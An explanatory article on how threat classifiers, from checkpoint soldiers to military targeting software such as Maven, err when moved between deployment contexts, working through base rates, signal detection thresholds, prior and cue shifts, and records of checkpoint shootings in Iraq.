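# Threat classification errors when autonomous systems move between deployment contexts

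## What a threat classifier does and what changes when it moves

A threat classifier is a person, rule or machine that sorts encounters into "threat" and "not a threat". Examples include a sentry who decides whether an approaching car carries a bomb and a scanner that raises an alarm over a suitcase. Both rely on cues, which are observable features, such as speed, shape or a failure to stop, that are evidence of a threat but not proof. A classifier's deployment context is the place, period, population and mission in which it works. Whoever trained or designed the classifier fitted it to one such context, knowingly or not. When it moves to another, its mistakes can change even if the classifier itself stays the same.

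### From a soldier with a procedure to a weapon that selects targets

In the simplest military case, a soldier at a roadblock watches for vehicles that do not slow down, signals to them, and fires only after a graded series of warnings. This procedure is called escalation of force. Software can take over part of this work. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, combined radar signals, drone and satellite imagery, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield in 2026. Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a given target. It supports the people who choose targets but does not fire weapons itself.

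US policy classifies autonomy in weapons by who selects the target. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and rank potential targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. If an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, the directive classes the weapon as operator-supervised, a type of autonomous weapon.

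Real systems do not fit neatly into these levels. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy radar emitters on its own in the early 1990s, arguably met the definition of an autonomous weapon. The US company Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. The same hardware can therefore be semi-autonomous under one policy and autonomous under another. US policy also does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. This wording may change, because a 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review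 and update the directive within 90 days.

### Four outcomes and the arithmetic of rare threats

Suppose that 10,000 vehicles pass a checkpoint and 10 of them are threats. The base rate, the share of encounters that really are threats, is then 0.1 percent. Suppose also that the classifier flags nine of the ten threats and about 1 percent of the harmless vehicles. Every vehicle falls into one of four cells:

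| | Flagged | Passed over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 9 (hits) | 1 (miss) | 10 |
| Harmless | 100 (false alarms) | 9,890 (correct rejections) | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

Read along the rows, this is a good classifier, with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The guard who answers the alarms has a different experience. Of 109 flagged vehicles, nine are threats, so the predictive value, the share of flagged cases that really are threats, is about 8 percent. Eleven alarms in every twelve are false. The general relation is:

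predictive value = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ [(base rate × hit rate) + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate]

When threats are this rare, harmless traffic sets off most of the alarms. The false alarm rate would have to fall below one in a thousand for even half of them to be genuine.

*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) attributes a long-running dispute between developers and operators to this arithmetic. Developers test for hit rates and false alarm rates, but operators experience the predictive value, and some start ignoring the alarms. In 1987, someone on a US warship off Bahrain switched off a radar system's audible alarm because the frequent beeping from false alarms bothered him. The radar operator was looking away when the system flashed its warning of an incoming Iraqi jet, so he missed it, and the attack killed 37 sailors. A year later, the crew of the USS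 *Vincennes* made the opposite error and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts that investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel.

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish misses from false alarms. A guard who waved every vehicle through the imaginary checkpoint would be right 99.9 percent of the time, slightly more often than the classifier in the table, but would stop no attacks. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures do not show how many of the errors were misses and how many were false alarms.

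In the table, "false alarm rate" means the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags. Cazares uses the phrase only for the number of false alarms per hour, area or distance, and warns that the two measures are sometimes confused with each other, or with predictive value, in defence documents. The share can't be calculated for a sensor that sweeps a road for buried bombs, because there is no natural count of the spots where it correctly raised no alarm. At a checkpoint, vehicles arrive one by one, so each can be counted in one of the table's four cells.

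A classifier's threshold is the amount of evidence at which it labels something a threat, and where to set it is partly a choice. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but also produces more false alarms. If a lower threshold would catch one more attacker but produce 300 more false alarms, lowering it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 300 times as bad as a false alarm. The cost ratio is how many times worse a miss is judged to be. Testing the sensor can't determine this ratio, because it depends on what happens to flagged vehicles. Stopping a car bomb may justify 300 extra two-minute boot searches, but it does not justify guards opening fire on 300 harmless vehicles. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of decisions made on uncertain evidence, provides a formula for calculating the threshold from the base rate and the cost ratio.

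Many machine classifiers also attach a probability to each case. Calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 8 in 100 of the vehicles it gives an 8 percent chance of being a threat should turn out to be threats. A well-calibrated classifier is not necessarily useful. A program that gave every vehicle at this checkpoint a probability of 0.1 percent would be perfectly calibrated but would detect no threats.

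### What can change between contexts

The base rate can change, as when a roadblock set up during an offensive stays in place after the fighting has moved on. This is a prior shift if threats and harmless cases each look the same as before. On a road where 1,000 of 10,000 vehicles are threats, the classifier in the table would produce 900 hits, 100 misses and 90 false alarms, for a predictive value of 91 percent. Suppose its designers had tuned it on that road, so that it assigns a 91 percent threat probability to every flagged vehicle. On the quiet road, its hit rate and false alarm rate would be the same, but it would still assign 91 percent when the true figure was 8 percent.

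The base rate also depends on a classifier's place in a larger procedure. In a hypothetical example from Cazares, an air cargo screener examines 10,100 items, 100 of which contain explosives. It flags 590 items, of which only 90, or 15 percent, are real threats. A second, more expensive screener examines those 590 and flags 88 of the threats and 20 of the harmless items, for a predictive value of 81 percent. Its predictive value is higher mostly because threats make up 15 percent of the items it examines, compared with about 1 percent of the full stream. With the same hit and false alarm rates on the full stream, its predictive value would be about 20 percent.

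A cue can change its meaning between contexts. A driver who ignores a hand signal is suspicious where everyone knows the signal, but probably just confused where nobody does. Such a cue shift is harder to deal with than a prior shift because it changes the hit rate and the false alarm rate, and the formula for predictive value can't give a reliable answer until both have been measured again. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. It also describes how developers might train a model on many landscapes but then tune and validate it only in temperate Europe, which makes it worse in the tropics even though its training data included tropical scenes. Both are scenarios rather than measurements,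 but it is well documented that performance drops rapidly outside familiar conditions.

The consequences of an error can change even when everything else stays the same. A false alarm that delays a lorry at a remote depot may kill a family at a site where the guards' next step is to shoot. An accuracy test will not reveal this change, because all four cells of the table stay the same, but the threshold is still wrong for the new setting.

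These changes often occur together, and enemies cause cue shifts deliberately through countermeasures. Unless an exemption applies, the Department of Defense requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon when its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those approved.

### Wrong records and wrongful decisions

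Some lethal mistakes look like classification errors but have another cause. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's figures. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) relays a New York Times account of the military investigation. According to that account, US officers built the target coordinates from outdated intelligence data while planning strikes on a naval base that had once included the school building. If so, the error was in the target data, and nobody mistook the school for a barracks that day. Changing a classifier's threshold would not have prevented the strike, but checking the site again might have.

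The boundary is not perfectly clear. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame officials who failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite imagery. That was also a classification failure, but it happened earlier, while analysts were compiling the target list. O'Connor summarises later reports that also cite ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November 2026, so software's role remains unsettled.

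A decision to fire can be wrongful even when the classification is right. A soldier may correctly recognise an enemy fighter and shoot him as he surrenders, or a commander may strike a genuine military target knowing that the attack will kill far too many bystanders. The Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, and it includes unacceptable collateral damage, so a count of these engagements can include strikes on correctly classified targets as well as false alarms. An honest error also does not settle whether a strike was lawful. Human Rights Watch insists that the military must take all feasible precautions to avoid civilian harm, whether or not it meant to hit civilians.

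### Soldiers as evidence about machines

Human checkpoints serve as evidence about machines because they are the best documented case of fast, lethal classification when threats are rare. Guards have seconds to decide, nearly all the drivers are harmless, and an error in either direction can kill. Military reports describe many of these encounters individually. Outsiders know much less about the errors of targeting software; the Minab findings, for example, are unpublished. At least the arithmetic is the same for both guards and software, since predictive value depends on the base rate and the two error rates.

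The psychology of soldiers carries over less well to machines. A soldier who misses a car bomb may die, and fear can push the threshold for identifying a threat well below anything in the written procedure. Software has no such fear, so it may not raise some of the false alarms that soldiers raise at checkpoints. But if developers train a model on soldiers' past decisions as though they were correct, the model will reproduce the effects of that fear.

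Soldiers also differ in how jumpy or patient they are, so their mistakes vary to some extent. Copies of one program share the same flaws, so if the software misclassifies a local type of van at one post, it will misclassify that van at every post on the same day. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told O'Connor that machines now do so much of the work of turning intelligence into target recommendations that design flaws easily lead to "outsized problems". The pace adds to the difficulty. With Maven's help, the US and Israeli campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, and Feldstein considers the time that operators have for review "exceedingly small".

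A guard who has watched ten drivers brake late at the same bend can make allowance for the eleventh, while a fixed model repeats its error until someone retrains it. Retraining can then correct every copy at once, which no army can do with the habits of its soldiers. But someone has to find the error first. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the decision afterwards, which matters more than whether a human or a machine made it.

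## Signal detection theory: how the right threshold depends on the setting

Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar and other electronic signals. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, trace its formula for the best threshold to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, and apply it to HIV tests and the detection of cracks in aircraft wings. The theory separates the quality of a classifier's evidence from how much evidence it requires before raising an alarm. The distinction matters when a classifier moves to a new setting, because its owners can reset the threshold quickly, but doing so doesn't improve the evidence.

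### Two overlapping curves

The theory assumes that a classifier reduces everything it observes about a case to a single number that measures the strength of the evidence. At a checkpoint, this number might combine a vehicle's speed, how late it brakes and whether the driver responds to signals. Threats usually score higher than harmless vehicles, but not always, because most cues are ambiguous. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a scowl, which may indicate a threat or just intense concentration. A graph of how often each score occurs therefore has two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless cases and one for threats.

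In the standard version, which Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives step by step, the two curves have the same width. The average harmless case scores 0, and the unit of evidence is one standard deviation, the usual measure of a curve's spread. The average threat then scores d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which measures discriminability:

d′ = (average threat score − average harmless score) ÷ standard deviation

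If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the evidence is worthless. The example in this section uses a d′ of 2, which is respectable for a real test. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns list published values of 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying faces, 2.0 for a blood test for prostate cancer and 1.5 to 2.3 for polygraphs, and note that values of 3 or more are rare. The imaginary checkpoint classifier, with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, would need a d′ of about 3.6, which is higher than almost any value on their list.

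The threshold is a vertical line across the graph. The part of the threat curve to its right is the hit rate, and the part of the harmless curve to its right is the false alarm rate. Moving the line to the right reduces both:

| Threshold (distance above the harmless average) | False alarm rate | Hit rate if d′ = 2 | Hit rate if d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 50% |
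| 2.10 | 1.8% | 46% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 15.9% | 2.3% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. Each value of d′ has its own curve, and changing the threshold only moves the classifier along it. Without the curve, people can easily mistake a change of threshold for a change in quality. Swets and colleagues imagine a radiologist who finds 80 percent of cancers with a false alarm rate of 20 percent, and then, with a more lenient threshold, finds 95 percent with a false alarm rate of 50 percent. Both results correspond to a d′ of about 1.7, so the radiologist has become more cautious about missing cancers but no better at recognising them.

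Developers often summarise the curve by the area beneath it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. With a d′ of 2, this chance is 92 percent. The area describes the evidence well, but it doesn't depend on the threshold or the base rate, so it can't show whether a classifier's threshold is right for a particular road. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) add in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that the area often overstates how reliable a model's scores are in real use, because it ignores errors in the probabilities the model reports.

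### The formula for the best threshold

Suppose that a vehicle arrives with a certain score. Passing it over does harm only if it is a threat, and flagging it does harm only if it is harmless. On average, flagging is the better choice when

probability of a threat × cost of a miss > probability of a harmless case × cost of a false alarm

Each cost is the difference between getting that kind of case wrong and getting it right. The probabilities depend on both the base rate and the score, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two. It multiplies the odds of a threat before anyone looks at the vehicle, p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the base rate, by the likelihood ratio. This is the height of the threat curve at the vehicle's score divided by the height of the harmless curve, or how many times more often a threat produces that score than a harmless vehicle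 does. Putting these odds into the inequality and rearranging gives the rule:

flag when likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

The two factors on the right often conflict. Landy uses the example of airport baggage screeners, who rarely see a bomb, which calls for a strict threshold, but who could let a plane be destroyed if they missed one, which calls for a lenient threshold. With bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, so the rule converts into a single cut-off on the evidence scale:

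threshold = d′ ÷ 2 + ln(required likelihood ratio) ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a busy road in a war zone where 10 percent of vehicles are threats, and suppose that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The required likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.197, so the threshold is 1 + 2.197 ÷ 2, or 2.10. Of 10,000 vehicles, 1,000 are threats and the classifier flags 461 of them, a hit rate of 46 percent. It also flags 161 of the 9,000 harmless vehicles, a false alarm rate of 1.8 percent. The predictive value is 461 ÷ 622, or 74 percent.

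To keep the arithmetic simple, this example treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and the best threshold under that assumption misses more than half of all threats. Lowering the threshold to 1 would catch about 380 more threats but would also raise about 1,270 more false alarms.

### The same threshold on a quieter road

Now suppose the army moves the classifier to a road where one vehicle in 1,000 is a threat, and that threats and harmless vehicles look exactly as they did before. This is a pure prior shift. The hit rate and false alarm rate stay at 46 and 1.8 percent, so repeating the original acceptance test would reveal no problem. But only 10 of every 10,000 vehicles are now threats. The classifier flags about five of them, along with 179 harmless vehicles, so the predictive value falls from 74 percent to 2.5 percent.

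If the two errors are still equally bad, the required likelihood ratio on the quiet road is 999 and the best threshold is 4.45. In a million vehicles, the classifier would then flag only about seven of the 1,000 threats, along with about four harmless vehicles. That is nearly useless, but keeping the old threshold would be worse than having no classifier. It leads to about 184 errors per 10,000 vehicles, while guards who waved everyone through would make 10.

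The old threshold would be the best one on the quiet road only if a miss were 111 times as bad as a false alarm, because 999 ÷ 111 is 9. A commander who keeps it has therefore gone from treating the two errors as equally bad to treating a miss as 111 times as bad, probably without noticing. Nobody chose the new ratio, though it may be sensible, depending on what happens to flagged vehicles.

According to Swets and colleagues, manufacturers chose the thresholds for early HIV tests when the tests screened donated blood, and left them unchanged when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. A false alarm had meant discarding a pint of good blood, but now it meant telling a healthy person that they might have HIV. The base rate also varied, from an estimated 30 infections per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. Even if the consequences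 of each error were the same for both groups, the likelihood ratio required to call a result positive would range from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors.

### When harmless behaviour looks more suspicious

On a third road, threats are as rare as on the quiet one, but local drivers don't know the soldiers' hand signals and brake late. This cue shift raises all harmless drivers' scores by 1 point, so the harmless curve centres on 1 while the threat curve stays at 2. With the threshold still at 2.10, the hit rate remains 46 percent, but the false alarm rate rises from 1.8 to 13.6 percent. The classifier's predictive value falls to about 0.3 percent, or one real threat in roughly 300 alarms.

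Raising the threshold by 1 as well, to 3.10, returns the false alarm rate to 1.8 percent but lowers the hit rate from 46 to 13.6 percent. The distance between the curves has shrunk from 2 to 1, so the last column of the table now applies, where the hit rate is lower for every false alarm rate. No threshold can restore the old pair of rates, because that pair lies on a different ROC curve.

The loss is easier to judge as a total cost. Suppose that the commander really does consider a miss 111 times as bad as a false alarm, and count each false alarm as one unit of cost:

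| Setting on a road with 10 threats per 10,000 vehicles | Cost per 10,000 vehicles |
|---|---|
| Before the cue shift, threshold 2.10 | 778 |
| After the cue shift, threshold 2.10 | 1,957 |
| After the cue shift, best threshold (3.70) | 1,095 |
| No classifier, every vehicle waved through | 1,110 |

After the shift, keeping the old threshold does far more harm than switching the classifier off, and even the best threshold is barely better than switching it off. Only better evidence would help, such as a sensor that detects explosives or a sign that drivers can read. But if harmless drivers in the new place are unusually orderly, the curves move apart and the classifier performs better than it did before the move.

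### Correcting a probability for a new base rate

After a prior shift, the owners of a classifier that reports probabilities can correct them without retraining the model:

new odds = old odds × [new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds]

Base-rate odds are p ÷ (1 − p). *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) derives an equivalent formula for any number of categories from Bayes' theorem. In the running example, a vehicle that scores 3 has a likelihood ratio of about 55. On the busy road, its odds of being a threat are about 6 to 1, a probability of 86 percent. On the quiet road, the base-rate odds are lower by a factor of 111 (1 to 999 instead of 1 to 9). The vehicle's odds of being a threat fall by the same factor, so the correct probability is 5.2 percent.

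A model that is well calibrated in its original setting still needs this step when it moves to a new one. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows with simulated data that even the best possible classifier for the original setting needs a correction before its probabilities match the frequencies in the new one. Some models need the correction from their first day in service. Flores and colleagues point out, for example, that developers of medical scoring rules often deliberately train them on a more even mix of sick and healthy people than a clinic sees.

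The correction assumes a pure prior shift, which *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) defines formally. Machine learning researchers also call this label shift, target shift or prior probability shift. They distinguish it from covariate shift, which *Shift Happens* (2021) defines as a change in how often each kind of observation occurs while its meaning stays the same. For example, a road might have more fast drivers than before, while any given speed remains as suspicious as it was.

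A cue shift breaks the assumption. On the road with the late-braking drivers, the likelihood ratio for a vehicle that scores 3 is about 4.5 instead of 55, because many more harmless vehicles now score that high. The vehicle's true probability of being a threat is about 0.45 percent, but the correction still gives 5.2 percent, more than 11 times too high. A different multiplier would not fix this, because the old likelihood ratio is about 12 times too high at a score of 3 but only 1.6 times too high at a score of 1. Correcting the probabilities would require new data on how harmless vehicles behave on that road.

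Mistaking one kind of shift for the other can be dangerous. If a classifier suddenly flags 13.6 percent of vehicles, threats may have become more common or harmless drivers may have started to look more suspicious. An analyst who assumed a prior shift and estimated the base rate from the number of alarms would conclude that 27 percent of vehicles on this road were threats, when the true share is 0.1 percent. Using that estimate in the formula would lower the threshold and produce even more false alarms.

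### Attackers who know the cues

Attackers can also move the curves deliberately. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) studies people who respond to a classifier by changing what it observes about them without changing what they really are, as when a malware author disguises the parts of a program that a detector checks. Researchers usually model this as a game in which the designer moves first. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024), for example, the adversary produces new data after observing what the classifier can do.

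At the checkpoint, an attacker who learns that the guards look for late braking will brake early. If all attackers lower their scores by 1 in this way, d′ falls to 1, as it did when harmless drivers began to look more suspicious, but the error rates change differently. The hit rate drops from 46 to 13.6 percent, while the false alarm rate stays at 1.8 percent. On the quiet road, the number of flagged vehicles per 10,000 falls only from about 184 to 181, because nearly all the alarms were already false. Guards who monitored only the number of alarms would not notice the change until an attack succeeded.

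Keeping the cues secret makes it harder for attackers to look harmless, but it also prevents harmless drivers from learning how to do so. Clear instructions to slow down at a marked line may therefore be worth publishing, even though attackers can follow them too. Cues that are hard to fake, such as traces of explosive, lose less of their value when attackers know about them.

Another defence is to make decisions partly random. Scurich and colleagues report that the US Transportation Security Administration chooses passengers for quicker airport screening at random, with better odds for those with safer scores, so that no attacker can count on a light check. In their model, however, a moderate amount of randomness raises the average loss per passenger from 0.16 to 0.30, assuming a d′ of 2, equal numbers of low-risk and other passengers, and equal losses for each type of error. They had no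 data on the agency's actual scores or on how many attackers randomness deters, so they could not determine whether the deterrence justifies the increase.

### Who sets the cost ratio?

The formula needs a number for how much worse one error is than the other, and many people doubt that anyone can supply it when both errors kill. The same objection arose in the 1970s, when diplomats were negotiating an addition to the Geneva Conventions. Its rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and some complained that this required a comparison of "incommensurate values". Schmitt and Schauss (2019) recount this history in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* and propose an inequality much like the one above. An attack on an uncertain target is justified, in their version, when the value of the desired effect times its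 probability exceeds the value of the unintended harm times its probability. But they warn against applying it mechanically, because nobody can put exact numbers on those values.

They are right about the numbers, but every threshold implies a cost ratio once the base rate is known, whether or not anyone states it. It also implies a minimum probability of threat at which the classifier will flag someone. On the quiet road, the threshold of 2.10 implies a minimum of 0.9 percent. By contrast, US policy in 2013 required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. If near certainty means 90 percent, the policy implies that a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as letting a real target go. The cost ratios implied by the two standards differ by a factor of about 1,000, which is useful to know even if neither figure is exactly right.

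Some planners avoid the question by setting a maximum false alarm rate and catching as many threats as possible within it. Swets and colleagues mention this as a legitimate goal, and it is easy to explain to the public. But a fixed rate of 1.8 percent implies a cost ratio of 1 on the busy road and 111 on the quiet one. Fixing the rate is therefore a good way to limit the burden on innocent people, but it applies different values in different settings.

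Even people who accept that there must be a ratio will disagree about what it should be. Soldiers at a checkpoint may die if they miss a bomb, while the people in the cars suffer most of the false alarms. Suppose that soldiers on the quiet road consider a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and local residents consider it 10 times as bad. At the soldiers' threshold, the system would catch about eight of the 10 threats in 10,000 vehicles and flag nearly 1,600 harmless ones. At the residents' threshold, it would catch one threat and flag five harmless vehicles.

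Schmitt and Schauss found no agreed legal level of certainty for deciding that someone is a lawful target. Under Britain's military manual, people get the benefit of "substantial doubt", but this does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. But the legal philosopher Adil Haque argues that mistakenly killing an innocent person is morally worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill. Schmitt and Schauss reject Haque's approach because it brings moral philosophy into the law, and they accept more uncertainty when the target has more military value.

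Public opinion does not settle the cost ratio either. *Not Just a War Theory* found that most Americans would risk the deaths of some US soldiers to spare a larger number of foreign civilians, but strongly favoured protecting the soldiers. In a survey described in OpenGlobalRights' *Use of force*, 44 percent preferred a larger strike that would kill 180 more Afghan civilians, even when military leaders had concluded that it would have little impact on the war. Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler (2025), in *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments*, ran six studies in Israel and the United States and found that people on the right consistently accepted more unintended civilian deaths than people on the left. The gap persisted when the countries were fictional. These studies asked about bystanders killed in strikes on known targets, not how sure a guard should be that a driver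 is a threat, but they make consensus on the cost ratio seem unlikely.

Some apparent disagreements about values may be about the base rate. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024), in *What I don't know can hurt you*, found that people tend to assume unidentified bystanders in a combat zone are enemies. Someone who makes that assumption can approve a dangerous strike without placing a low value on civilian lives. Writing down the base rate and the cost ratio separately would at least show which of them is in dispute.

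If no one in authority chooses a threshold, the operators will each choose their own. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks. Their false alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100 percent, which Swets and colleagues describe as a total lack of control over thresholds. For a lethal system, there is a strong case for having an accountable commander make the decision explicitly and record the ratio, so that lawyers, soldiers and representatives of affected civilians can contest it. Scurich and colleagues call the choice an inherently subjective value judgment, and it remains one even when a formula is used.

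A more practical difficulty is that nobody at a new checkpoint knows the base rate. Staff who have let 3,000 vehicles through without an attack can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only base rates above 0.1 percent. With a cost ratio of 111, the best threshold is 0.94 at a base rate of one in 100, which gives a hit rate of 85 percent, and 3.25 at a base rate of one in 10,000, which gives a hit rate of 11 percent. Flores and colleagues suggest evaluating a classifier across the whole plausible range of base rates and averaging the results. This helps in choosing between classifiers, but it does not reduce the uncertainty about the base rate, and a range this wide leaves the best threshold largely undetermined. Planners can still rule out thresholds that would be wrong at every base rate in the range.

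Finally, flagging a vehicle is a separate decision from firing on it. Swets and colleagues handle this by setting several thresholds on the same scale, one for each of a series of increasingly serious actions. The threshold for waving a car aside can be low even if the one for opening fire is very high. In the running example, a 90 percent standard for lethal force on the quiet road would require a score of 5.55, which only about one threat in 5,000 would reach. Evidence of this quality could justify many searches but almost no shooting, so guards would need to learn much more about a flagged vehicle before firing on it.

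A later check helps more when it adds new information. If a second check on the quiet road also has a d′ of 2 and uses the same threshold, but looks at independent evidence, the predictive value rises from 2.5 to about 40 percent, although the two checks together catch only 21 percent of threats. If the second guard only looks at the car's speed again, the predictive value hardly changes. Even a second test that adds information may not be enough when threats are rare. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate for company employees, about 0.3 percent of whom had HIV. An employee who tested positive on both a screening test and a more accurate confirmatory test still had only a 13 percent probability of being infected.

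## Records of checkpoint shootings and the escalation-of-force procedure

The written escalation-of-force procedure resembles the series of thresholds that Swets and colleagues recommend, but each step also supplies evidence for the next, because soldiers judge an approaching driver mostly by how he reacts to their warnings. Military records from Iraq and Afghanistan describe hundreds of cases in which this judgment was wrong. They also contain enough data to estimate roughly how strongly a driver's failure to react indicates a threat.

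### From crowd control to car bombs

Randall Bagwell, a US Army lawyer who had been chief of operational law for the coalition in Iraq, traces the procedure's history in The Army Lawyer (2008). Soldiers traditionally used it in riot control and peacekeeping, where there was no declared enemy. In the textbook case, a squad stands between two ethnic groups, and an angry crowd approaches and throws rocks. The soldiers shout at the crowd to go home, show their weapons, shove people back, fire a warning shot, and finally shoot at specific attackers. The crowd has already shown it is hostile by throwing rocks, so the steps only limit how much force the soldiers use in reply. Soldiers may skip steps when someone's life is in immediate danger.

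In Iraq and Afghanistan, insurgents dressed like civilians, and soldiers repeatedly shot people who posed no threat. Many civilians died at checkpoints and around convoys in the spring and summer of 2005. Commanders in Iraq then adopted the escalation-of-force steps, previously used to respond to known threats, to identify who was hostile. They expected innocent drivers to obey a warning and insurgents to ignore it.

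Training did not keep up with the change. Soldiers still learned to begin the steps only after they saw a hostile act or hostile intent, but the instructions on the card they carried in Iraq were to use the steps "to determine whether hostile act/intent exists". Taken literally, the training required a guard to decide that a driver was hostile before waving a flag to find out. Some training materials added the terms "perceived" and "overt" hostile intent. Bagwell thinks this made matters worse because soldiers then had to tell several kinds of intent apart in a few seconds.

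NATO's escalation-of-force procedure for vehicles in Afghanistan had five levels: shout, show a weapon, fire a warning shot, fire one shot into the grille or tyres, and destroy the vehicle or kill the occupants. Keller and Katsikopoulos point out in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research* that soldiers got practically no guidance on when to move from one level to the next. Their instructions were to use graduated measures "if time and circumstances permit".

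Bagwell proposed a separate procedure, the threat assessment process, with three parts: get the driver's attention, communicate what he must do, and decide whether he is a threat. A soldier can start signaling when a vehicle approaches, without first treating the driver as a threat. The parts can overlap, and the measures have no fixed order. The soldier bases his decision on everything he has noticed, including the driver's reaction, the number of people in the car and whether their hands are visible. He uses force only after identifying a threat, and may then choose an appropriate level without trying milder ones first.

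The most useful change requires the soldier to consider whether the driver noticed and understood the warning before holding disobedience against him. But the process has no rule for combining the cues. Keller and Katsikopoulos object to this, and they worry that soldiers could use its language to justify decisions really based on disobedience alone. Bagwell deliberately left the decision open because he trusted trained judgment more than rote steps. The process is hard to test, though, because almost any shooting can be described afterwards as its outcome.

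### Shootings in Iraq, 2003 to 2009

US combat units in Iraq sometimes changed deployment context within two days. In an April 2003 report reproduced in Human Rights Watch's *Hearts and Minds*, an infantry commander wrote that his soldiers had to run a checkpoint near Najaf less than 48 hours after their first battle, with no training for it and no interpreters. Less than 48 hours later they were in heavy combat again. He wrote that soldiers who had just fought enemies in civilian clothes had difficulty trusting people in civilian clothes. They based their expectations of how common threats were on the battlefield, and they had no time to form new ones. Higher commanders did not adjust the procedure either. When Marines in southern Iraq killed an unarmed driver that month because one of them feared a suicide bombing, a US general told reporters that the rules of engagement had not changed,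 according to PBS (2003).

Human Rights Watch estimated that US forces killed 94 civilians in Baghdad in legally questionable circumstances between 1 May and 30 September 2003. Its researchers confirmed 20 of these deaths and took most of the others from police records, a local human rights group and the press. The total also includes deaths from house raids and wild return fire after ambushes, so it is not a count of checkpoint errors. The interviews help explain how checkpoints failed. Soldiers moved them constantly and marked some of them badly, few units had interpreters, and some soldiers shouted contradictory orders in English to stay in the car and to get out of it.

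On the night of 7 August 2003, soldiers searching houses in the al-Slaikh district blocked a street where the electricity was out. A 20-year-old student drove towards them fast, with music blaring and his interior light on, which would have made it hard to see out. The soldiers shouted, fired warning shots at the ground, and killed him when he drove through the checkpoint. A neighbour who watched thought he had been afraid of hijackers. A couple and their four children were in the car behind. The mother and another witness said that soldiers fired on this car without warning, killing the father and three of the children. Army investigators found that the soldiers had followed the rules of engagement.

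Most of what outsiders know about later years comes from a leaked database of nearly 400,000 US military reports from 2004 to 2009, described in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Iraq war logs* (2010). In an article republished as Truthout's *Iraq*, the Bureau counted 13,963 incidents at checkpoints or involving convoys. Most ended harmlessly, but 832 people died, including 681 civilians and 120 insurgents. Channel 4 News' *Iraq war files* (2010), which drew on the same research, adds 2,218 wounded civilians and 13 dead coalition soldiers. Al Jazeera also had early access to the files, and the Los Angeles Times' *WikiLeaks documents give Iraqis a fuller picture of war* (2010) reports Al Jazeera's count of 680 civilians killed. The close agreement suggests careful counting, but it can't show that the files are complete, because both counts used the same files.

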